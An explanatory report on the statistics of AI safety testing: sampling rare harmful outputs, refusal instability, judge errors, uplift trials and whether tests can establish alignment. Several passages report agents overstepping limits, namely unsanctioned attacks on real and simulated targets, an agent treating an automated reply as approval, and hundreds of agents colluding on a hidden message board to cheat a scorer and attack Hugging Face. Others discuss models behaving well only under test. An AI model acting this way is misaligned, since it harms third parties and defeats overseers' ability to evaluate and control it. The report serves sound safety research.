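| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

As the number of samples per request increased, the number of requests that Olmo-3-7B answered harmfully rose from one to 56. The number of samples also affected which model looked safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more of them after about 1,000 samples per request.

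The last column counts a request if even one of its 10,000 answers was harmful, so the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B is a share of requests, not of answers. If each answer to a request has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful, the request has a 63% chance of being counted. The comparison changes both the temperature and the number of answers, so it can't show how much each contributes. Temperature 1 is a realistic setting, though, since several companies now fix it there.

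### Estimating a rare risk with fewer samples

The experiment needed more than three million answers from each model. *Importance sampling*, an established statistical method for rare events, can reduce that number. Angell and colleagues draw answers from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the alteration:

estimated risk = (1/k) × the sum, over k answers, of [ p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ) ] × h(xᵢ)

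Here p(xᵢ) is the probability of answer xᵢ under the original model and q(xᵢ) is its probability under the altered copy. Safe answers add nothing to the sum, and each harmful answer adds the ratio p/q.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, the copy gives one once in ten tries, and the copy is 1,000 times more likely to give each harmful answer. Of 500 answers from the copy, about 50 will be harmful. Weighting each of these by 0.001 to offset its higher likelihood gives an estimate of 50 × 0.001 / 500 = 0.0001, which matches the original model's rate. A tester who drew 500 answers from the original model would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answers.

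In practice the ratio differs between answers. If the copy rarely produces a kind of harm that is fairly common in the original, its ratio is very large when it does appear, so the estimate varies widely. If the copy can never produce that harm, the estimate omits it. Angell and colleagues therefore keep the copy close to the original and use a tenth of the requests to choose the version whose estimates should vary least.

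Importance sampling estimates from 1,000 samples per request generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. The estimated saving was 10 to 20 times overall, and the method could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. Further tests measured sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, and hallucination, using 20 leading questions for each. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greater for the rarer behaviour.

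The ordinary samples are only a rough standard of comparison. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 give an estimated risk of 0.1%, with a 95% interval of about 0.05% to 0.18%. The researchers also had to leave out requests that produced no harmful answer in 10,000 tries. One of their published estimates is 5 × 10⁻¹², which is too low to confirm with any feasible amount of ordinary sampling.

The method requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can use it on open-weight models but not on most commercial assistants. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single questions, with models that do not write out reasoning before they answer.

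### Another wording, another risk

Angell and colleagues used more efficient estimates to check how much a risk depends on wording. They had Grok 3 reword 309 of the requests 25 times each to imitate different users asking the same thing, rather than to get around safeguards. The rewordings generally kept the meaning, but many changed the risk by several orders of magnitude.

For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B had an estimated risk of 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ with the original wording and 0.28 with the riskiest rewording, about two million times higher. The highest of 25 estimates tends to be too high, but when the researchers drew ordinary samples for the rewordings with the highest estimates, harmful answers appeared sooner.

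This severely limits what the 3/n rule can establish. If the estimate for the original wording is right, 30,000 answers to it would almost certainly all be clean, but a user who phrased the request differently could face a risk above one in four.

A tester with a budget of 30,000 answers could instead draw one answer to each of 30,000 prompts, picked at random from realistic use. If none failed, the rule would put the average risk over such prompts below 1 in 10,000, but the test would not show how that risk is spread. Every prompt might have a risk of 1 in 10,000, or one prompt in 10,000 might fail every time. These two cases need different fixes, and the tester would have to draw repeated answers to the same prompts to tell them apart.

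### Forecasting the worst prompt

A deployed model receives far more prompts than anyone can test, so the riskiest prompt it receives will probably be riskier than any tested beforehand. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict how much riskier. They measure the probability that each test prompt produces a particular behaviour, which is the same idea as query risk, and extrapolate from the highest probabilities.

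The extrapolation relies on extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p. The method assumes that, among the riskiest prompts, the score also rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. It fits a line to the ten highest test scores and extends it to the size of the deployment.

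On this assumption, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log₁₀ p by the same factor. Suppose a test of 1,000 prompts suggests that one prompt in 100 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁴. The factor is then 4/6, and the forecast continues like this:

| Share of prompts | −log₁₀ p | Probability of the behaviour, at least |
|---|---|---|
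| 1 in 100 (measured) | 6 | 0.0001% |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | 1.7% |

Sampling one answer to each of the 1,000 test prompts would very probably have revealed no unwanted behaviour. But a deployment with 100,000 prompts would be expected to include one prompt that produces the behaviour about once in 60 tries.

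Jones and colleagues tested the method on two Claude models and their base versions, using prompts that sought information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual maximum 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 prompts were used to forecast for 90,000.

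These are useful results for such a long extrapolation, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the main method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give developers false confidence.

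The forecasts assume that the test prompts and the later prompts come from the same source. If users start asking for different things, the fitted line may no longer apply. The fit is sensitive to chance, since it uses only ten points. In most of the experiments, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of a fixed harmful text or of a keyword within it, because sampling whole answers would have taken too much computation. A model can express the same harmful content in many ways, so the probability of one text can be much lower than the query risk.

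Angell and colleagues replaced this stand-in with their own estimates of query risk. They used 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests and accurately predicted the highest risks among the other 70%. The test was probably easy because they split the rewordings at random, so versions of the same request would have ended up on both sides.

Besides the risk from the worst prompt, Jones and colleagues forecast *aggregate risk*, the chance that at least one of n prompts produces the behaviour when each receives one answer. If 50,000 prompts each had a risk of 1 in 10,000, that chance would be above 99%, although no prompt would seem dangerous alone.

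### Refusals that change between runs

Finding rare harmful outputs takes thousands of samples, but a model may both refuse and comply with the same prompt within five. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) gave 876 harmful prompts to four open-weight assistants with 7 to 12 billion weights. Each assistant answered every prompt at four temperatures, with five random seeds (the numbers that initialize random sampling) at each temperature. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The table gives the share of prompts whose five answers did not all receive the same label.

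| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 7.8% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% | 13.9% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% | 16.8% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% | 19.4% |

The flips at temperature 0 come partly from server effects like those Thinking Machines described and partly from the judge. Many flips at every temperature were mild, such as a refusal in one run and a heavily hedged answer in another. Over all 20 runs, labels changed for 24.9% of prompts. This share fell to 17.8% when Larsen counted partial compliance as compliance, and to 11.4% when he counted it as refusal. For Llama 3.1 8B, labels were especially unstable on requests for copyrighted text but very stable on the 15 prompts about self-harm.

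More flips do not mean more harm. Full compliance was least common at temperature 1, at 3.0% of answers, although Larsen suspects that some answers at that setting were too incoherent to be useful. A higher temperature moves probability away from the model's most common behavior, which should make harm more likely for prompts it usually refuses and less likely for prompts it usually answers. The overall effect therefore depends on the mix of prompts.

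Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, also found mixed effects of temperature. In a first experiment on Gemma 3N, the failure rate rose from 5.5% at temperature 0 to 7.6% at temperature 1. In the main comparison of four models, which tested temperatures up to 0.8, the rate barely changed for three models and fell from about 8% to 3% for GPT-OSS-20B. Gibberish counted as a failure, and other failures made up less than two percentage points of GPT-OSS-20B's rate at temperature 0, so most of the drop must have come from less gibberish.

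Larsen recommends at least three samples per prompt, and ten when a test covers several temperatures. He bases this on how often the majority label in a smaller sample matches the one in the full set. For Llama 3.1 8B, one answer gave the same label as the majority of all 20 for 92.5% of prompts, while the majority label matched for 95.1% with three answers and 97.8% with ten.

A majority label is a poor target for safety tests concerned with rare harm. If a model refuses a harmful request 19 times and complies once, the majority label is "refusal", and three samples will usually give the same label, despite the observed compliance rate of 5%. Even after five refusals in a row, the 95% upper bound on the compliance rate is 45%. Three samples are therefore far too few to establish that a model is safe, though they may be enough to describe its usual behaviour.

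### What more sampling adds

Broadwater's main comparison used about 90 prompts from AIR-BENCH, a benchmark based on regulations and company policies. Four models first answered each prompt three times at temperature 0, as an ordinary benchmark might require, and scored between about 0.77 and 0.99 out of 1. Each model then answered each prompt 100 times at the same temperature, and the share of prompts with no failures fell for all four.

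That drop was almost inevitable, since extra answers can add failures but can't remove them. In a companion paper, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) concludes that testing with few samples systematically underestimates the risk. It does underestimate the share of prompts with at least one failure, but the average failure rate has the same expected value with one answer per prompt as with 100. More answers make that average more precise and show which prompts the failures come from.

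Broadwater found that estimated failure rates stabilized after about 20 to 50 samples per prompt. This makes sense for failures that occur in several percent of samples. For rarer failures, a stable estimate can be misleading, because an estimate that stays at zero for 50 samples also looks stable, even though the upper bound on the true rate is still about 6%.

### Who decides what is harmful

These studies use automatic judges because people can't read millions of answers, and some of a model's apparent variance comes from the judge. Larsen looked at prompts for which a model had produced exactly the same text five times at temperature 0. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave mixed labels to the identical answers for 9 of 154 such prompts with Qwen 2.5 and 1 of 643 with Llama. The judge was sampling at its default temperature, which probably contributed.

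Judges can also disagree systematically. In Larsen's study, two judges labelled the same 35,005 answers. One rated 1,955 as fully compliant and the other 2,915, almost 50% more.

False alarms accumulate as samples are added. If a judge wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000, and a model gives 10,000 safe answers to each request, the judge would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests. Results can also depend heavily on the judging method. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sampled an older Llama model 100 times on each of 50 unaltered requests. A check for standard refusal phrases counted every request as a success for the person asking, whereas a model judge counted half of them.

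The same problem could affect the results of Angell and colleagues, who acknowledge that judges make mistakes. If their judge raised false alarms equally often for every model, false alarms could account for at most 17.9% of requests, the figure for Olmo-3-7B. This is far below the 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. However, Larsen's figures suggest that judge errors can differ considerably between models. Having people read the flagged answers would remove many false alarms.

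The judge that screens a model's answers can miss harmful ones, which raises the number of samples a safety test needs. If a judge catches only half of the harmful answers and flags none in a sample of n, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harmful answers is about 6/n instead of 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 then takes about 60,000 samples instead of 30,000.

The definition of a failure can matter as much as the judge's accuracy. Broadwater calculates the expected number of failures by multiplying the number of answers by the failure rate. For 100,000 answers at temperature 0, the results for two of the models were as follows.

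| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N | GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 5,361 | 1,262 | 4.2 |
| Harmful answers and other failures to refuse | 19,504 | 1,715 | 11.4 |
| All of these, plus gibberish | 19,504 | 7,821 | 2.5 |

Gemma looks worse by every definition, but the gap ranges from 2.5 to 11.4 times. The figures also apply only to 100,000 prompts like those in the test, which were deliberately risky, not to 100,000 ordinary conversations.

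### When samples are not independent

The 3/n rule assumes that samples are independent. Broadwater makes the same assumption and warns that shared servers and other conditions could make answers resemble each other, which would make the calculated uncertainty too small. If answers came in groups of ten identical answers, 30,000 clean samples would contain only 3,000 independent ones, and the bound would rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000.

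Greedy decoding (temperature 0) is the extreme case of low output variance. Under this setting, Llama 3.1 8B gave the same answer all five times to 73.4% of Larsen's prompts, so most of the repeated runs added no information about what the model might do at a higher temperature.

Testers need more care in assuming that harmful actions are independent when they test *agents*, which are models that carry out long tasks by using software. One unusual decision early in a task can lead to several harmful actions later. For example, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, ran one challenge 122 times with several models during a routine test of hacking skills. It later found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet, all from 10 of the runs.

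At least one such action occurred in 8% of runs. Dividing the 19 actions by 122 would give 16%, but actions within the same run were not independent draws. The 8% is not the rate for any particular model, because 17 of the actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two from GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Rates in current evaluations

In a September 2026 evaluation, AISI measured how often OpenAI's models carried out a complete supply-chain attack (an attack on software that other people's systems depend on) during a simulated security test. Nobody had asked for the attacks, and the targets were outside the scope of the test. GPT-6 Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

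Because the behaviour appeared in 29.2% of runs, a single run would have missed it 71% of the time, and three runs would have missed it 35% of the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, ten runs would have had about an even chance of missing it.

GPT-5.5's rate of zero is harder to interpret. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* notes that it came from a smaller set of tests. About 46 clean runs are needed to bring the upper bound on its rate down to 6.3%, the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol. With fewer runs, the zero would not show that GPT-5.5 was safer.

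These rates can't be applied directly to ordinary use. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally block such activity and used no live systems. The main limitation, according to AISI, is that a model may behave differently if it notices signs of a simulation. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local systems were in scope, Astra still attacked other simulated targets, but only occasionally.

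Deciding what counts as unsanctioned also takes judgment. Astra often asked for permission and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgment. Help Net Security reports that Astra sometimes treated this reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

Runs like these are long and expensive, so testers can rarely do thousands. AISI has released optstop, a tool that continues sampling where the results are uncertain and stops where they are precise enough. Small samples also limit what testers can conclude about a model's capabilities. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra completed a simulated network attack in all 12 of its runs. By the same reasoning as the 3/n rule, 12 successes out of 12 are consistent with a true success rate as low as 78%.

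A large number of runs gives a precise rate, but only for the tasks tested. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes another simulation, in which Astra received 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks, or about 6 per 10,000. GPT-5.6 Sol received 73, so Astra looked safer there, the opposite of AISI's result. Both findings could be right, because the two simulations gave the models different tasks.

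OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". More samples can tighten the bound on the failure rate within a tested setting, but that bound doesn't cover untested situations or kinds of behaviour that testers didn't think to count.

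## How does novelty affect safety testing?

A model can do harm without producing anything new, for example by repeating someone's home address, a whole novel or a published laboratory method. New kinds of harm are harder to test for, because most safety tests and filters rely on known examples.

### Harm without novelty

When a model leaks private data, the harm comes from the output being a copy rather than something new. An invented phone number is mostly useless, but a real one can expose its owner to harassment. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) recovered hundreds of passages word for word from GPT-2, including names, phone numbers and email addresses. Some of the passages appeared in only one training document, so a model can leak even a fact that is rare on the web.

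Copyright infringement also depends on how closely the output matches a source. A model that reproduces most of a *Harry Potter* novel, as some have, may infringe copyright because its output is not original. Whether it does is partly a legal question, but anyone with the book can check how much the model copied. Testers can therefore recognise private data and copied books fairly easily, although they may need many samples to find rare leaks.

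Dangerous information is harder to judge. A model can help someone by finding facts, explaining jargon and answering follow-up questions, even though every fact in its answer may already be in a library. The same answer doesn't help someone who could have found it with one search.

### Help compared with what?

*Counterfactual uplift* is the help a model gives beyond what a person could get without it:

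uplift = P(success with the model and other sources) − P(success with the other sources alone)

Researchers often report the ratio of the two probabilities rather than their difference. If a model raises someone's chance of success from 2% to 3%, the uplift is one percentage point and the ratio is 1.5. If 1,000 people tried, about ten more would succeed.

Uplift depends on the user as well as the output. A summary of well-known methods may greatly help a student and not help a specialist at all, even though it contains nothing that hasn't already been published.

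The risk a model appears to add also depends on which other sources it is compared with. For biological and chemical threats, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main document on severe risks, compares a model with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's equivalent, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of a baseline for novel weapons. A fixed date matters because a moving baseline can hide a large change. If each of five successive models raises the chance of success by 20% over its predecessor, no single release looks alarming, but together they multiply the original chance by about 2.5.

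### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

A model may do well on written biology questions without helping anyone do laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this in the summer of 2025 with 153 people who had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They randomly assigned 77 to use leading models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked.

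Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks, which together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a type of virus common in gene therapy. The researchers provided a laboratory and safety training but no protocols, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main outcome was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the model group succeeded (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). One more success in the model group would have made the rates almost equal.

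The trial had too few successes to rule out a substantial effect in either direction. The ratio of the success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models either cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

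Other measures suggest there may be a modest benefit. In the model group, 68.8% completed the cell culture task, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The model group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. A statistical model that pooled all five tasks estimated that access to language models multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

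The models were often wrong about which DNA sequences and reagents to use, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The participants probably lacked manual technique, among other things, and technique is easier to learn from a video than from text.

The trial is a weak guide to current models because participants started with older ones, such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and gained access to GPT-5 only in August 2025. Anthropic later judged that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed its threshold for helping people with basic technical training to make known weapons, according to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on that model's system card. The trial could also overstate what a novice can do alone, since it supplied the equipment and materials and split the work into separate tasks.

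It also did not test experienced users. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. A trained scientist can spot a wrong reagent and ask a better question, so the same model might help an expert more than a novice, or in different ways.

### Known and novel threats

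Anthropic and OpenAI both set separate thresholds for known and novel threats. Anthropic's two thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2, cover chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI's High and Critical levels apply to several kinds of risk.

| | Mainly known threats | Mainly novel threats |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, chemical and biological | CB-1: the model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | CB-2: the model can replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a novel weapon |
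| OpenAI, chemical and biological | High: the model gives novices meaningful counterfactual help in creating known threats | Critical: the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the full process for a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity | High: the model removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks | Critical: the model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out novel attacks from a broad goal |

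The columns differ in more than novelty. CB-1 and OpenAI's High level for biology concern novices, while the novel-weapon thresholds mostly concern experts. A model can also reach OpenAI's Critical level through autonomy, by completing the whole process of making a known, regulated biological agent without human help.

In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI places GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity because, with the right tools, it can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. The model may find these flaws with familiar techniques, so it can be hard to say whether its output is novel.

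OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model at the High level, and also during development for a model at the Critical level. The published framework dates from April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach in May 2026. By August, the company was rewriting it as its models approached or reached the Critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

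In May 2026, Anthropic changed its CB-2 threshold from one about help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing to one about whether a model could functionally replace a world-leading specialist. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* notes that Anthropic considers the change a clarification. The new wording seems narrower, since a model could help such a team a great deal without replacing the specialist. It also makes the intended comparison more concrete.

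Known threats are easier to test for because experts already know what a correct answer looks like. For a novel weapon, testers have no known answer to compare with the model's output, and building the weapon to see whether the design works would be indefensible. They have to rely on related tasks and expert judgement, which makes them more likely to overestimate or underestimate the danger.

### What known examples leave out

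Developers often screen a model's prompts and answers with *classifiers*, programs that learn from labelled examples to recognise harmful material. A classifier can recognise a new example if it resembles the ones it learned from, but its score on familiar cases is weak evidence of how well it will handle unfamiliar ones.

Suppose that 99% of harmful answers belong to known kinds, and a classifier catches 99% of these answers. The remaining 1% belong to an unfamiliar kind, and the classifier catches 20% of them. A test that uses only known kinds gives a miss rate of 1%. The true rate is 1.8%, and almost half of the misses are of the unfamiliar kind. If attackers discover the gap and the unfamiliar share rises to 20%, the miss rate rises to 16.8%, even though the classifier is unchanged.

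One remedy is to keep adding examples. Anthropic said in October 2024 plans, which it still lists with its policy (Anthropic, 2026), that it would regularly update its classifiers with harmful patterns from monitoring, outside researchers and its own testers. Regular updates shorten the time that classifiers miss a new harmful pattern, but someone still has to find the first example.

A broader classifier can block a whole subject, including dangerous answers nobody has thought of, but it also blocks legitimate work. In August 2026, Anthropic cut biology blocks on Claude Fable 5 by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but continued to block dual-use work in areas such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). The size of the cut doesn't show how many dangerous answers, if any, the old filter had stopped.

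In 2024, Anthropic dropped its prespecified evaluations, explaining that such tests can miss emerging risks and can also be stricter than the danger warrants. It now requires a broader argument for why a model is safe enough. Testers can therefore include new evidence, but they also have more discretion over what counts as evidence.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objects that OpenAI's framework covers only specific, named and measurable threats. To track a risk fully, OpenAI requires a plausible route to severe harm and a way to measure progress towards it, among other criteria. A danger that nobody has imagined can't meet these criteria. OpenAI does keep a second list of risks that fall short of them, such as models undermining their own safeguards, so the framework isn't limited to threats OpenAI can already measure. But someone still has to name a risk before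 OpenAI can add it to either list.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of many agents in separate sandboxes, or isolated computing environments. Even so, about 1,200 of them began communicating on an unauthorized message board and helping each other cheat. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying what had happened. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, reports that the agents most often joined the attack to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Many wrongly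 believed that the scorer would fail them if their cheating was obvious.

Cheating on tests and breaking into computers were familiar risks, and OpenAI had already listed long autonomous operations and the undermining of safeguards among the risks it was studying. The combination was unforeseen. Hundreds of agents from supposedly separate runs worked together for days on a project that none of their tasks called for. Another investigator published a post titled *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

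Testing a single agent, even repeatedly, could easily have missed this behavior because the agent would have had no others to join. A search for agents that wanted to harm people might also have missed it. Greenblatt reports that the agents seldom seemed motivated to deceive humans, even though they tried to disguise their cheating.

The investigation can't show how common such behaviour is. It covered about 1,300 transcripts, almost all from 7 to 13 July, a period OpenAI selected because of the incident. According to OpenAI, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May. The investigators' agreement with OpenAI also excluded the question of how well its safeguards had worked. OpenAI now uses several layers of protection so that a single failure is less likely to lead to harm (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026).

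### Can a finite number of tests establish alignment?

A model is *aligned* if its behaviour reliably follows human values or intentions. The philosopher Marcus Arvan argues in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (Scientific American) that no test can establish that a model is aligned.

Arvan argues that a model could face an enormous number of situations, that testers can only ever observe a few of them, and that many different rules fit the same observations. He compares the rule "tell humans the truth" with a rule to tell the truth until the model has gained power over humanity, and then lie. A model would behave identically under either rule until it gained that power, so no earlier test could distinguish them. Arvan adds that a misaligned model would have a reason to hide its goals. He thinks studying the model's internal workings has the same limit, because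 that evidence is finite too.

The number of possible prompts is finite, because prompts are strings of tokens from a finite vocabulary and every model limits their length. Arvan mistakenly calls the number uncountable, but the error barely affects his argument, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ prompts of just 100 tokens.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the underlying problem famous in the 1950s with an invented colour, "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is as good an example of grue as of green. People still expect the next emerald to be green, and most philosophers who discuss the puzzle want to explain why that is reasonable rather than abandon prediction.

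One reply to Arvan is that his argument would also count against trusting bridges and pilots. Nobody can test a bridge under every load or observe a pilot in every emergency, so finite evidence about either is also compatible with a sudden failure. Arvan proposes controlling AI as societies control people, through policing, military force and social incentives, but confidence in that remedy also has to come from finite experience of what deters misbehaviour.

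A further reply is that safety decisions need probabilities, not proof. Bayes' rule shows what the tests contribute:

odds of rule A over rule B after the tests = odds before the tests × P(results | A) / P(results | B)

If both rules predict the same results, the last fraction is 1 and the tests leave the odds unchanged, as Arvan correctly argues. But the odds before the tests need not be even, because a rule that switches to lying on an arbitrary date is unlikely to emerge from training unless something in training favours it.

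A more worrying rule is "behave well whenever this looks like a test". It is simple, and training could favour it if developers reward good behaviour in settings that a model can recognise as tests. Thousands more tests of the same kind would not make this rule less likely. More realistic tests would help, because a model can't follow the rule successfully if it can't distinguish the tests from real use. Evidence about a model's internal mechanisms might also help, since two rules can produce the same answers in different ways, but researchers can't yet read a model's weights reliably enough to tell which rule it follows.

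Developers already make their case in terms of likelihood. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed in the models it covers. The evidence includes experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to cause problems, and tests of the models themselves. Anthropic acknowledges two limitations that Arvan's argument draws on: models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes, and misalignment confined to certain contexts may be harder to find than it expects.

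Training could also aim for good judgement in cases no one listed. OpenAI revised its Model Spec, a public guide to how its models should behave, partly to help them apply human values in unfamiliar situations, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. The company said its current models don't yet fully reflect the revised guide. Arvan would reply that a model may learn a different interpretation of those values, and that the difference would show only in unfamiliar situations.

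### Removing the dangerous knowledge

A developer who can't test every prompt could try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by filtering its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text about biological threats before training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The filtered models lacked much of this knowledge and showed no measurable loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text.

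However, the filtered models could use the missing information when the researchers supplied it in the prompt. Filtering had removed facts but not the general ability to read and apply them. A model with a search tool might therefore recover what its developer had filtered out, unless the developer also controls the search.

A model might also work out a fact missing from its training data. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues tested this in *Connecting the Dots* (2024) by training a model on the distances between known cities and one identified only by a code name. Distances to several known cities are enough to locate the hidden one. The model could then state that the city was Paris and answer questions about it, without seeing the distances again or writing out any reasoning. Other models learned from individual coin flips whether a coin was biased.

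This is a clear case of harmless-looking documents together revealing something that no single document contains. The ability was unreliable, however, especially in smaller models and for more complex patterns. Hazardous laboratory work is also much less clear-cut than geography, and the novices' trouble with bench technique suggests that knowing the facts may not be enough. But current models are far more capable than those in the experiment, so developers have little basis for assuming that they would fail in the same way.

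Even so, filtering seems worthwhile because it makes misuse harder, particularly for open-weight models, whose safeguards users can alter. A developer still has to test the filtered model, and the test should include search tools and related documents.

### Do similar models fail together?

If different models produce similar outputs, they could also make the same mistakes, which would make them less useful for checking each other. Suppose two models each miss 1% of dangerous cases, and one checks the other's work. If their errors are independent, both will miss only 0.01% of dangerous cases, but if they miss exactly the same cases, that figure rises to 1% and the second model adds no protection.

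Real models lie somewhere between these extremes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of benchmark questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing wrong answers at random on four-choice questions would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. The questions tested knowledge and reasoning, so the result doesn't show how often safeguards fail together.

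Different models are also increasingly likely to find the same bugs. This is one reason Anthropic will give software maintainers 30 days instead of 90 to fix serious flaws before it publishes them, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). The change starts with reports Anthropic sends in January 2027. Defenders can use the overlap between models to find flaws before attackers do, but keeping a flaw secret protects users for less time.

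*The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) argues that homogeneity is a central safety problem because models that amplify the most common patterns in their data erase minorities and gradually narrow what people can imagine. In the paper's example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote love stories about nurses, it made the nurse a woman in a heterosexual relationship by default. This is evidence of a stereotype in one older model, and the paper does not test whether similar models fail at the same time.

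The Hugging Face incident looks like a shared failure, since one internal OpenAI model accounted for most of the activity. But the agents also exchanged messages, so it is unclear how much of the failure came from their similarity and how much from their communication.

Developers sometimes want uniform behaviour. Rios-Sialer notes that post-training deliberately pushes answers towards what developers consider safe. If a model refuses a dangerous request in the same way every time, test results depend less on luck, and users can't get around the refusal by trying again. Varied metaphors don't carry the risks of varied refusals, so a developer could reasonably want uniform refusals and varied stories from the same model.

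Similarity between models matters most when one is supposed to catch the other's mistakes. Testers can measure it by giving both models the same cases and counting the failures they share.
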